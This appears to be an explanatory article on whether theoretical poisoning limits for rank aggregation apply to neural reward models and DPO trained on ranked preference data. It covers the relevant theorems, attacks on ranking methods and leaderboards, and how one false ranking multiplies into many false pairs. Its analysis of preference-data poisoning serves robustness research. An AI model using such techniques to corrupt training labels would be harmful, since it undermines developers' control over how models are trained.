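# Do poisoning results for rank aggregation carry over to neural reward models trained on k-way rankings?

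## What do rank aggregation and reward models have in common, and where do they differ?

Rank aggregation combines many separate judgements, such as match results, votes or answers to "which of these two is better?", into one ordering. It gives a score to every item on a fixed list, such as the players in a chess league. A reward model does a similar job for text. Developers of language models collect judgements about which responses to a prompt people prefer, then fit a neural network that takes any prompt and response and returns a score. A higher score means that people would probably like the response better. The developers then use these scores to train the language model, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

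Rank aggregation and reward modelling usually rest on the same statistical model of preference, and false judgements in the data can spoil both. Theorists have proved many results about how much false data a ranking of fixed items can tolerate, but it is much less clear that those results apply to a reward model.

### A model for pairs and a model for lists

The shared model is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In the notation of Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, each item *i* has a score $u_i$, and the chance that *i* beats *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

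$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\sigma(u_i-u_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of about 1.1 gives odds of three to one. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the odds, so statisticians fix the scores with a convention, such as requiring them to sum to zero.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the randomness in comparisons between two texts to the annotators. In their model, each annotator sees the true quality of a response plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the model gives the formula above.

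The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. It builds a ranking from the top down: pick the best item from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If we number *K* items in the order of their ranking, the probability of that ranking is

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{\ell=j}^{K}e^{u_\ell}}$$

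With three items there are two factors, one for the choice among all three and one for the choice between the remaining two. With *K* = 2 there is only one factor, $e^{u_1}/(e^{u_1}+e^{u_2})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The Plackett–Luce model assumes Luce's choice axiom, which states that the relative odds of two items don't depend on what else is on the list, so any single pair taken from a Plackett–Luce ranking follows Bradley–Terry. This partly justifies rank breaking, the common practice of splitting a ranking into its implied pairs and fitting a pairwise model to them.

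### The same data, fitted twice

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the scores that make the observed judgements most probable. For example, annotators might judge three answers, A, B and C, to the prompt "How do I boil an egg?" They compare A with B four times and prefer A three times. They also compare B with C four times and prefer B three times, but they never compare A with C.

Suppose first that each answer has a free score of its own. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

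$$3\log\sigma(u_A-u_B)+\log\sigma(u_B-u_A)+3\log\sigma(u_B-u_C)+\log\sigma(u_C-u_B)$$

The likelihood is largest when the model's probabilities match the observed shares, so A's score exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.10, and B's exceeds C's by the same amount. Nobody compared A with C, but the fit still puts A ahead of C by 2.20, or odds of nine to one, because both were compared with B. If we add D and E, two answers to a different prompt, "How do I change a tyre?", and nobody has compared them with anything, their scores do not appear in the likelihood, so any values fit equally well.

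Now let a function produce the scores. Say that an answer's score is *w* times the number of steps it spells out, and that A has three steps, B two and C one. The eight judgements are the same as before, but there is only one parameter to fit:

$$6\log\sigma(w)+2\log\sigma(-w)$$

The best value is again *w* = log 3, and the gaps between the egg answers are the same as with free scores. The difference is that the tyre answers now have scores too.

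| Answer | Steps | Comparisons | Free score | Score from shared *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (egg) | 3 | 4 | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| B (egg) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2.20 |
| C (egg) | 1 | 4 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| D (tyre) | 5 | 0 | undetermined | 5.49 |
| E (tyre) | 2 | 0 | undetermined | 2.20 |

The fitted function predicts that annotators would prefer D to E with odds of 27 to 1, although no annotator ever saw an answer about tyres. This prediction could easily be wrong, because people may want detailed answers about eggs but brief ones about tyres when they are at the roadside. Whoever chose this function assumed that the same preference holds for both topics, which the egg labels cannot confirm or rule out.

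A real reward model has billions of parameters in place of *w*. In the usual design, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model processes the prompt and response, and an added linear layer turns its internal representation at the last token into a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). For a prompt *x* with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this loss as logistic regression on reward differences.

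Theorists often study a model that lies between rank aggregation and neural reward models. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The feature vector φ comes from a language model with its last layer removed, and it stays fixed while θ is fitted. The egg example has this form, with a single feature. The linear model is a simplification, since developers normally train the features too, but it has the shared parameters that matter here. Zhu and colleagues point out that most ranking theory lacks them. That theory covers estimating a separate score for each item, where nothing ties one item's score to another's.

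Sun and colleagues show that reward-model data has too few comparisons to give every response a free score and use the older theory directly. They contrast it with another use of Bradley–Terry, a public chatbot arena where the items are the chatbots. There they count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model, so free scores work well. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses come with *N*/2 comparisons, but estimating *N* free scores takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*.

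The fit would have no finite, unique maximum likelihood solution. Ford proved in 1957, and Fang and colleagues restate, that such a solution exists if and only if, however we split the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A response with one win and no losses violates this condition, as does the top response in a single ranking, and its best-fitting score is infinite. The condition also fails because answers to different prompts are never compared.

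A shared function avoids this by pooling comparisons across prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that when a neural network takes fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts) as input, its error in predicting preferences goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, that training comes close to the best possible fit, and that the labels are honest draws from the preference model.

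### Where rankings of responses come from

A k-way label is one annotator's ranking of several responses to the same prompt. The standard example comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors and having them rank between four and nine responses at a time. They used rankings to collect comparisons faster, since one ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses in it. The reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts.

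Ouyang and colleagues used rank breaking, which splits each ranking into the pairs it implies, and trained the reward model with a pairwise loss. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Putting all the pairs from each prompt in one batch element solved the problem. Their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

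In work published in 2025 and 2026, people mostly judge two responses at a time. Lambert gives a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" as a typical format, which developers usually reduce to a winner and a loser before training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 821 pairwise judgements from 87 participants. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, so honest labels are noisy even when they come from the same person.

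AI judges now do much of the labeling for longer lists. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, several language models label every pair among the selected responses to a prompt. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a judge model replaces human annotators and scores responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Scoring several responses to the same prompt this way produces a ranking with ties. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), Wu, Qian and colleagues say that many modern preference datasets are naturally lists, and they also study a setup in which a reward model ranks new lists during training.

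People are still involved, though. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human and AI labeling and found that language models guided by people and given similar examples matched verified labels 8 to 12 percentage points more often than people working without such tools. The leading companies mostly keep their practices secret. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, so it is unclear whether any of these companies still pay people to rank nine responses.

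The source of the labels affects who could tamper with them. A company can vet and monitor the annotators it hires. *Users as Annotators* (2025) examines taking preference labels from a chatbot's users, over whom the company has far less control.

### From labels to a trained model

Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the policy, the usual name for the language model under training. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The objective also has a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with:

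$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate for text that resembles its training data, and a policy optimized hard enough will eventually produce text that doesn't.

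Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the objective above, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

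The awkward term *Z*(*x*), a sum over every possible response, depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels, and what remains is a loss written directly in terms of the policy:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

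The same cancellation works for Plackett–Luce rankings. DPO is therefore still a Bradley–Terry fit with shared parameters, and a false label affects the policy directly, without a separate reward model. There is a small difference from rank aggregation, where comparisons among a connected set of fixed items determine the scores up to one constant, while comparisons within prompts leave one constant undetermined for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that these constants don't affect the optimal policy.

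### False labels

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what training produces. The glossary in NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), defines *label flipping* as the case where the attacker can change only the training labels.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes two commonly studied kinds of attack on preference data. A label flip reverses a comparison already in the dataset, so the dataset stays the same size and the attacker can't choose the prompts or responses. Injection adds new comparisons, and the attacker can write the text as well as the label.

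Attackers in rank aggregation research make much the same changes to the data. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022) lets the attacker add, delete or flip any number of comparisons, and leaves the case of a limited attacker as an open question. *Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation* (2024) describes earlier work that caps the number of changes, and this cap is the attacker's budget. Any claim about robustness needs to assume a budget, because an attacker who can rewrite all the data can usually get any ranking they want.

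When the labels are rankings, a poison rate means little unless we know whether it counts annotators, rankings or implied pairs. One dishonest contractor on a team of 40 is 2.5% of the annotators, but that contractor's share of the rankings depends on how many each person completed, and the share of implied pairs also depends on the length of the lists. A poison rate also isn't comparable to an ordinary error rate. Honest annotators disagree a quarter of the time or more, but their mistakes point in various directions and partly cancel, whereas an attacker can choose labels that all push the same way.

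In the egg example, shared parameters let false labels on one prompt change the scores on another. Suppose an attacker flips two of the six labels that favoured the more detailed answer. Four labels now favour each side, *w* falls to zero, and D loses its entire lead over E on a question about tyres, where the attacker changed no labels. If D and E had free scores and comparisons of their own, no number of false labels about eggs could change those scores, because no comparison links the two prompts. The classical guarantees assume free scores on a fixed list, so they may not all hold when one learned function scores everything.

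## How much corruption can a ranking of fixed items survive?

For a fixed list of items, theorists know exactly when false comparisons can make the true scores impossible to recover. The position of the false comparisons matters as much as their number. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) proves the central theorem.

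Agarwal and colleagues work with a comparison graph, in which the items are vertices and an edge joins any two items that annotators compared. Each edge is labelled with the share of *L* comparisons that one of the two items won. The attacker knows the true scores and all the honest data, and can add edges, delete them or change their labels to any value. One corrupted edge therefore represents a whole batch of *L* comparisons. To remove sampling noise, they first let *L* grow without limit, so that every honest label equals the true Bradley–Terry probability. They then ask whether the labels still determine the true scores.

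### An attack that leaves no trace

Their example has five items, whose true strengths $s_i=e^{u_i}$ are in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21, so item 5 is the best and item 1 the worst. Item *i* beats item *j* with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Annotators compared seven of the ten possible pairs. An attacker who wants to promote items 1 and 2 changes only the three edges that join them to the other items.

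| Pair | True win share of the first item | Reported win share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | **7/11** |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | **7/11** |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | **7/9** |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

All seven reported labels fit strengths of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly. Item 2 is now first, and item 1 has risen from last place to second. The attacker doubled the strengths of items 1 and 2 and multiplied the others by 4/7, so the ratios within each group stayed the same. The scores of items 1 and 2 both rose by log 3.5, or about 1.25, relative to the others. The attack can't be detected from the labels, because they are all consistent with each other.

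The attacker needs to falsify only two of the three edges. The true strengths then conflict with two labels and the false strengths with only one, so an analyst who looks for the explanation with the fewest bad labels will pick the wrong one. Item 5 is even easier to attack because it has only two edges. If one is false, the analyst has two incompatible accounts of item 5 and no way to choose between them.

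### The cut-majority theorem

A cut is any division of the items into two groups, *S* and the rest, and an edge crosses the cut if it joins the two groups. Write $E_u$ for the uncorrupted edges in the graph that the analyst receives and $E_a$ for the corrupted ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the true scores are identifiable if and only if, for every cut,

$$|E_u(S,V\setminus S)|>|E_a(S,V\setminus S)|$$

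The majority is necessary because an attacker could pick a cut and relabel half of its crossing edges to fit shifted strengths, as in the example. Half of the crossing edges would then support the true strengths and half the shifted ones, with no way to tell which half is honest. This direction of the theorem assumes that the false labels are coordinated. Careless false labels that support no single alternative could make up most of a cut and still leave the true scores recoverable.

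A majority is sufficient because two different sets of strengths can't both agree with most of the edges across every cut. We can group the items into classes within which the two sets differ only by a constant factor. An edge between two classes can agree with at most one of the sets, because an edge that agreed with both would put its two items in the same class. The two sets therefore can't both agree with most of the edges across a cut that separates one class from all the others.

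The theorem also gives a way to test a proposed set of strengths, because only the true strengths agree with most of the edges across every cut. But the test is impractical for long lists, since 50 items have more than 500 trillion cuts.

### One quarter of the edges at each item

Agarwal and colleagues find a limit that analysts can check one item at a time for Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which every pair of items has the same independent chance *p* of having an edge. With *n* items, each item has about *np* edges, and the theorem requires *np* to be at least a large constant times log *n*. The attacker may add, delete or change at most a share γ of the edges at each item. With high probability, the true scores are identifiable if γ is below one quarter by any fixed margin, and some attack makes them unidentifiable if γ is above one quarter by any fixed margin.

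The 1/4 threshold comes from counting edges. Any group of *s* items that makes up no more than half the list has about $s(n-s)p$ edges leaving it, which is at least $snp/2$. The attacker can corrupt at most $\gamma np$ edges at each item, or $\gamma snp$ across the group. This is less than half of the edges leaving the group whenever γ is below 1/4. The worst case for the analyst is a cut through the middle of the list. About half of each item's edges cross that cut, so an attacker who corrupts half of those has used a quarter of the edges at each item.

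Below the threshold, an answer is easy to check because only the true strengths agree with slightly more than three quarters of the edges at every item. Wrong strengths can agree with almost three quarters, so a simple majority at each item isn't enough.

This limit fails for graphs with sparse cuts, where few edges connect two large groups. Suppose that 100 items form two groups of 50, that annotators compared every pair within each group, and that each item has just one edge to the other group. Of the 2,500 edges, 50 cross between the groups. An attacker can make it impossible to tell how the two groups compare by corrupting 25 of the crossing edges, which are 1% of all edges and at most 2% of those at any one item. Agarwal and colleagues show that as such graphs grow, even a limit of order 1/*n* at each item is not enough.

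Sparse cuts are common in real data. In both GIF and Youtube, two datasets from earlier ranking research, Agarwal and colleagues found cuts where corrupting one edge was enough to break the majority condition.

These cuts are a problem even when no data is corrupted. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in the fitted score difference between two items in this setting. One term in the bound is the electrical resistance between the two items when each edge is treated as a resistor, which is high when few paths connect them. The other depends on the spectral gap, a measure of how well connected the whole graph is.

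### Finding false edges through cycles

The quarter threshold shows that the information is still in the data, but it gives no practical way to extract it. For that, Agarwal and colleagues use cycles in the graph. An honest label *p* for the pair (*u*, *v*) gives odds $p_{uv}/p_{vu}=s_u/s_v$, and when we multiply these odds around a closed loop, all the strengths cancel:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\frac{p_{v_iv_{i+1}}}{p_{v_{i+1}v_i}}=1$$

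In the five-item example, the loop from item 1 to item 3 to item 4 and back has honest odds of 1/2, 1 and 2, whose product is 1. If the attacker changes only the edge between items 1 and 3, the first factor becomes 7/4 and the product is 3.5, which proves that at least one of the three edges is corrupted. If the attacker also changes the edge between items 1 and 4, the last factor becomes 4/7 and the product is 1 again, so a product of 1 doesn't prove that the edges are honest.

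The repair algorithm combines the evidence from many cycles in a linear program. It gives each edge *e* a suspicion value *x*(*e*) between 0 and 1 and keeps the total as small as possible, under two constraints:

- The values around every inconsistent cycle of at most $4+\log n/\log(np)$ edges must sum to at least 1, since each such cycle contains a false edge.
- The values at each item must sum to no more than a share $\log(np)/(125\log n)$ of its edges, since the attacker's budget at each item has a limit.

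The algorithm then deletes every edge with a value of at least $\log(np)/(5\log n)$ and fits an ordinary ranking method to the remaining edges. It will probably delete some honest edges too, but the graph stays connected with high probability.

The proof relies on random graphs having short paths almost everywhere. Even after the attacker and the algorithm have removed or spoiled edges, a short path of honest edges still connects every two items. If a badly corrupted edge survived the pruning, it would form a short inconsistent cycle with the honest path between its ends. Every edge in that cycle would have a low suspicion value, and the values would sum to less than 1, which would violate the first constraint.

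With a finite number of comparisons per edge, honest labels are noisy, so the algorithm tolerates small deviations in the cycle products. Slightly false labels can therefore survive, but the error in the estimated strengths is still of order $\sqrt{\log n/L}$ when the ratio between the strongest and weakest items is bounded by a constant. This matches the best earlier results without an attacker.

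The guarantee covers corruption of up to $\log(np)/(125\log n)$ of the edges at each item. Since $np$ can't exceed $n$, this rate is at most 1/125, or 0.8%, while identification becomes impossible at 25%. The guarantee therefore allows no false edges at an item with fewer than 125 edges. In sparse graphs, the rate also shrinks slowly as the list grows. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether any efficient algorithm could do better in sparse graphs or handle every graph that satisfies the cut-majority condition.

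### How the repair performed in tests

In experiments, the pruning worked at corruption rates well above the rate its guarantee covers. Agarwal and colleagues generated random strengths for 50 items and a random graph with about eight edges per item. They split the items in half at random and corrupted edges across the cut to push one half down to 2% of the total strength, a version of the five-item attack. They tested corruption rates from 5% to 25%, with 50 trials at each rate. For a graph of this size, the proven rate is about 0.4%, far less than one edge per item.

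The baselines for the pruning were two unprotected methods, a maximum likelihood fit and accelerated spectral ranking, which computes scores from a random walk over the items. Their errors rose steadily with the corruption rate. The error after pruning stayed flat until the rate was high enough for some false edges to survive. The noisy version of the test used about 1,560 comparisons for each pair, which is more than reward-model datasets have.

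The real-data experiments needed graphs without weak cuts, so they used two datasets of complete rankings, Sushi and Irish, and extracted every pairwise comparison the rankings implied. They kept each comparison with probability 0.3 and then added false edges. Pruning again gave scores close to those from clean data, while the unprotected methods had large errors even at low corruption rates. The same was true when the attacker added false edges at random.

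These tests are encouraging but small. The Sushi graph had 16 items and the Irish graph 12, so each item had only three to five honest edges on average, and a corruption rate of 25% meant about one false edge per item. The true strength of each type of sushi is unknown, so the researchers used the scores that accelerated spectral ranking had fitted to the clean data as the truth. The attacker forged individual pairs after the rankings had been split into pairs, whereas a dishonest annotator would submit a whole false ranking.

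### Malicious voters

Corrupted edges are a natural model for a tampered database, but in crowdsourcing the threat is more likely to be a group of dishonest people whose votes are scattered among honest ones. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine study this case in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022). Of *K* voters, *F* are "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave in any way. The Byzantine voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and they can collude. The other voters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

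Rank Centrality, the unprotected method here, scores each item by the share of time a random walk spends on it. The walk moves from item to item, more often from a loser to an item that beat it. When all votes are honest, the error goes to zero as the data grows. Datar and colleagues prove that if any constant fraction of the voters is malicious, the relative error for some sets of scores stays above a constant multiple of *F*/*K*, no matter how many items or votes there are. This holds even when the malicious voters simply pick the weaker item every time.

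That constant is small, so the theorem alone doesn't show serious damage. If the strongest item is twice as strong as the weakest and 10% of voters are malicious, the proven minimum error is below 0.1%. In simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per pair, however, the correlation between the fitted and true rankings fell close to zero when about 30% of voters were malicious, so the output was little better than a random order.

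Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious voters before running Rank Centrality. It works through the items one at a time:

1. It picks *k* voters at random and asks each of them to compare the item with all of its neighbours in the graph.
2. It takes every way of marking the neighbours with a plus or a minus, and adds up each voter's answers with those signs.
3. For each pattern of signs, it finds the median total and flags the voters who are far from it.
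4. If too many voters are far from the median for the same pattern, it discards their votes on that item.

Honest voters' totals cluster together, so the median lies near their cluster as long as they are the majority. Dishonest voters whose answers look ordinary can't move the ranking much, so the method tolerates them. The number of sign patterns doubles with each extra neighbour, so a faster version splits the neighbours into small groups and checks each group separately.

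Datar and colleagues prove that the error goes to zero for any malicious share below one half, if the graph is random and enough voters judge each pair. At one half, no method can succeed for all possible scores. If half of the voters follow one set of scores and half follow another, the votes look the same whichever half is honest, so any method must get at least one of the two cases wrong at least half the time.

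The guarantee below one half applies in the limit of very long lists. For the faster version, the error bound includes a factor of $480\sqrt{\log\log n/\log n}$, which exceeds 200 for a million items, and a relative error of 1 is already useless. Datar and colleagues calculate that with the settings from the proof, the filter would not start removing voters until there were around $10^{21}$ items. They used looser settings in their experiments, where the fast version had about half the error of Rank Centrality. In a test on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, attackers submitted complete false rankings. The filter reduced the error in the scores for most attack strategies and shares of malicious voters, but improved the order only slightly, because several kinds of sushi were almost equally popular.

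### Why one limit is a quarter and the other a half

One threshold applies to corrupted edges and the other to malicious voters. An attacker who controls edges can concentrate them on one cut, and needs only a quarter of the edges at each item to outnumber the honest edges across that cut. Malicious voters can't choose their questions, because the algorithm assigns voters at random. Most pairs therefore have an honest majority if enough people vote on each.

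The corruption rate depends heavily on whether it counts voters or edges. Suppose that 1% of voters are malicious and 100 random voters judge each pair. About 63% of the pairs will include at least one malicious vote. If each of those pairs counts as a corrupted edge, the data is far above the one-quarter threshold, although a single bad vote in 100 barely changes a label. Datar and colleagues make this conversion for the pruning guarantee and find that the share of malicious voters it can handle shrinks to order $\log\log n/(\log n)^2$ in sparse graphs. This comparison favors their own method because it treats a slightly false edge as completely false.

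### Attacks on unprotected methods

The proofs above concern the worst an attacker could do. Two studies by overlapping teams built attacks on Rank Centrality and on HodgeRank, which uses least squares to fit score differences to the comparisons. Neither method protects against false data.

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* studies an attacker who has no budget limit and wants a chosen item to come first. It proves that an attacker who knows all the data can make HodgeRank output any target scores. The paper tests attacks on HodgeRank and Rank Centrality using 64,081 ballots for 14 candidates in a 2002 Irish election, which gave 652,817 implied pairwise comparisons. The HodgeRank attack put the chosen candidate first in all 12 tests, including those where the attacker saw only part of the data or only the final order. Of two attacks on Rank Centrality, one also succeeded in all 12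 tests and the other failed in all 12. On a noisier dataset, in which volunteers judged which of two photographed people was older, the HodgeRank attack succeeded in 14 of 15 tests but scrambled much of the remaining order.

*Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation* studies a more realistic attacker, who can only inject new comparisons during collection and can't change existing ones or see future ones. In the same election data, the attacker could inject at most about 5% as many comparisons as the full dataset contained. This was enough to move the candidate in second, third or fourth place to first under both methods, with the rest of the order as the attacker wanted. Simply injecting wins for the target raised the fourth-placed candidate no higher than second. The attack also succeeded every time in the age-judging data, but there the attacker could inject up to half as many comparisons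 as the dataset contained.

These attacks show that the common methods fail when an attacker has enough access, which doesn't contradict the theorems. The researchers didn't test the attacks against cycle pruning or Byzantine Spectral Ranking.

### Chatbot leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards are a current example of fixed-item ranking with money at stake. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a public set of about 100,000 of these votes, covering 55 models, without interfering with the live site.

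With extra votes equal to about 10% of the data, an attacker could raise a model by up to 20 places, and every tested model below second place could gain at least one. Gains of two or three places took extra votes equal to less than 2% of the data. Many of the useful votes were on matches between other models, since lowering a close rival's score also helps the target. The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000 votes.

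Fleisig and colleagues also found two ways to change the ranking without any false votes. Adding up to ten copies of a well-chosen rival model raised the target by up to 15 places. So did adding honest votes on prompts in a language that the target handled unusually well. Together, the two methods moved one model up 45 places. The contamination theorems don't cover these methods, because every vote is honest. The theorems also assume that each item has one true score, but a chatbot's quality varies with the prompt, so whoever picks the prompts affects the average. A modified fit that gives more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from copied rivals from 15 places to eight, but slightly raised the average gain.

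Closely matched items can swap places after a much smaller change. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two votes, or 0.003% of a Chatbot Arena dataset, changes which model comes first. In both votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a small open model. This doesn't conflict with the thresholds of a quarter or a half, which concern whether anyone could recover the true scores given enough honest data. Two almost equal scores can change order while both are still nearly correct.

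A guarantee for a particular ranking claim must therefore account for the margin. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) computes how many corrupted votes a claim such as "model A beats model B" can withstand, even if the attacker watches the leaderboard and chooses when to attack. Some orderings on Arena hold against about 2,000 forged votes, but the method couldn't certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Altering an existing vote uses up about twice as much of the tolerance as forging a new one, because it removes support from one side and adds it to the other.

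### What each result assumes

Besides free scores on a fixed list, the guarantees require Bradley–Terry to hold for the honest data.

| Result | What the poison rate counts | Other assumptions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut majority (Agarwal and colleagues) | Edges across each cut | Connected graph; unlimited comparisons on each honest edge | Scores are identifiable exactly when honest edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut |
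| One-quarter threshold (Agarwal and colleagues) | Edges at each item, including deletions | Random graph with enough edges; unlimited comparisons on each honest edge | Identifiable below 1/4; some attack prevents it above 1/4 |
| Cycle pruning (Agarwal and colleagues) | Edges at each item, including deletions | Random graph; many comparisons per edge; limited spread of strengths | Efficient recovery up to $\log(np)/(125\log n)$ |
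| Byzantine Spectral Ranking (Datar and colleagues) | Voters | Random graph; random assignment; known voter identities; many answers from each voter | Error goes to zero for any malicious share below 1/2 |
| One-half limit (Datar and colleagues) | Voters | Malicious voters can imitate honest ones with different scores | No method works for all scores at 1/2 or above |
| Attack with full editing (*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*) | Nothing; changes are unlimited | Attacker can edit collected data; unprotected method | Chosen item usually comes first |
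| Attack by injection (*Sequential Manipulation Against Rank Aggregation*) | Injected comparisons | Attacker acts during collection; unprotected method | Chosen item comes first in every reported election and age test |
| Leaderboard voting (Fleisig and colleagues) | Votes added to the dataset | Attacker can tell which models are competing; standard Bradley–Terry fit | Gains of up to 20 places with about 10% extra votes |

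## How many false comparisons does one false ranking create?

One false ranking of nine responses can create 36 false comparisons, because developers often train a reward model on every pair that a ranking implies. How much this helps an attacker depends on the length of the other rankings and on how the developers weight the pairs.

Rank breaking splits a ranking into the pairs it implies and treats each pair as if an annotator had judged it separately. If an annotator ranks four responses W, X, Y, Z, the ranking implies six pairs: W over X, W over Y, W over Z, X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z. A ranking of *K* responses implies *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) calls the method full rank breaking when it uses all the pairs and weights them equally. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*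 (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) also applies rank breaking when only the winning item is known, which implies *K* − 1 pairs.

A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls this approach straightforward, and researchers still use it. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by the arm's progress on its task. They trained one version of their reward model on the three, six or ten pairs that each ranking implied.

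### Counting the false pairs

The number of false pairs in a forged ranking is the number of pairs it puts in the opposite order from the honest ranking. This count is called the Kendall distance between the two rankings. The honest ranking is the one the annotator would have given in good faith, including any mistakes.

| Responses ranked | Implied pairs | False pairs if the whole order is reversed | False pairs if the last response moves to first | False pairs if two neighbours swap | Average false pairs in a random order |
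|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 1 | 18 |

The number of false pairs created by a full reversal grows roughly with the square of the list length. Moving a single response from last place to first creates far fewer, because it reverses only the *K* − 1 pairs that include that response. If the annotator names only a winner, choosing the worst of nine responses creates eight pairs, all of them false.

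Shorter lists limit the damage from one false ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people for preferences over more than seven options. Following that advice would cap the false pairs at 21 per ranking.

A full reversal can also maximize the Plackett–Luce loss. Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest loss under a model's current scores runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the model already orders the responses as an honest annotator would, that ranking is the exact reverse of the honest one. An attacker who cares about only one response may still prefer to promote it and leave the rest in a believable order.

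### Number and share

Creating more false pairs doesn't necessarily raise the poison rate, because honest rankings create more pairs too. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rankings of nine responses, which imply 36,000 pairs. An attacker who reverses ten rankings corrupts 360 pairs, so the poison rate is 1% whether we count rankings or pairs. If the attacker only moves the last response to first place in those ten rankings, the rate is still 1% of rankings but about 0.2% of pairs.

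An attacker can corrupt a larger share of the pairs than of the labels when lists differ in length and every pair counts equally. Suppose the dataset has 900 single comparisons and 100 rankings of nine responses. The rankings imply 3,600 pairs, so there are 4,500 pairs in all. Reversing ten of the rankings corrupts 1% of the labels but 360 of the 4,500 pairs, or 8%. Reversing all 100 would corrupt 10% of the labels and 80% of the pairs.

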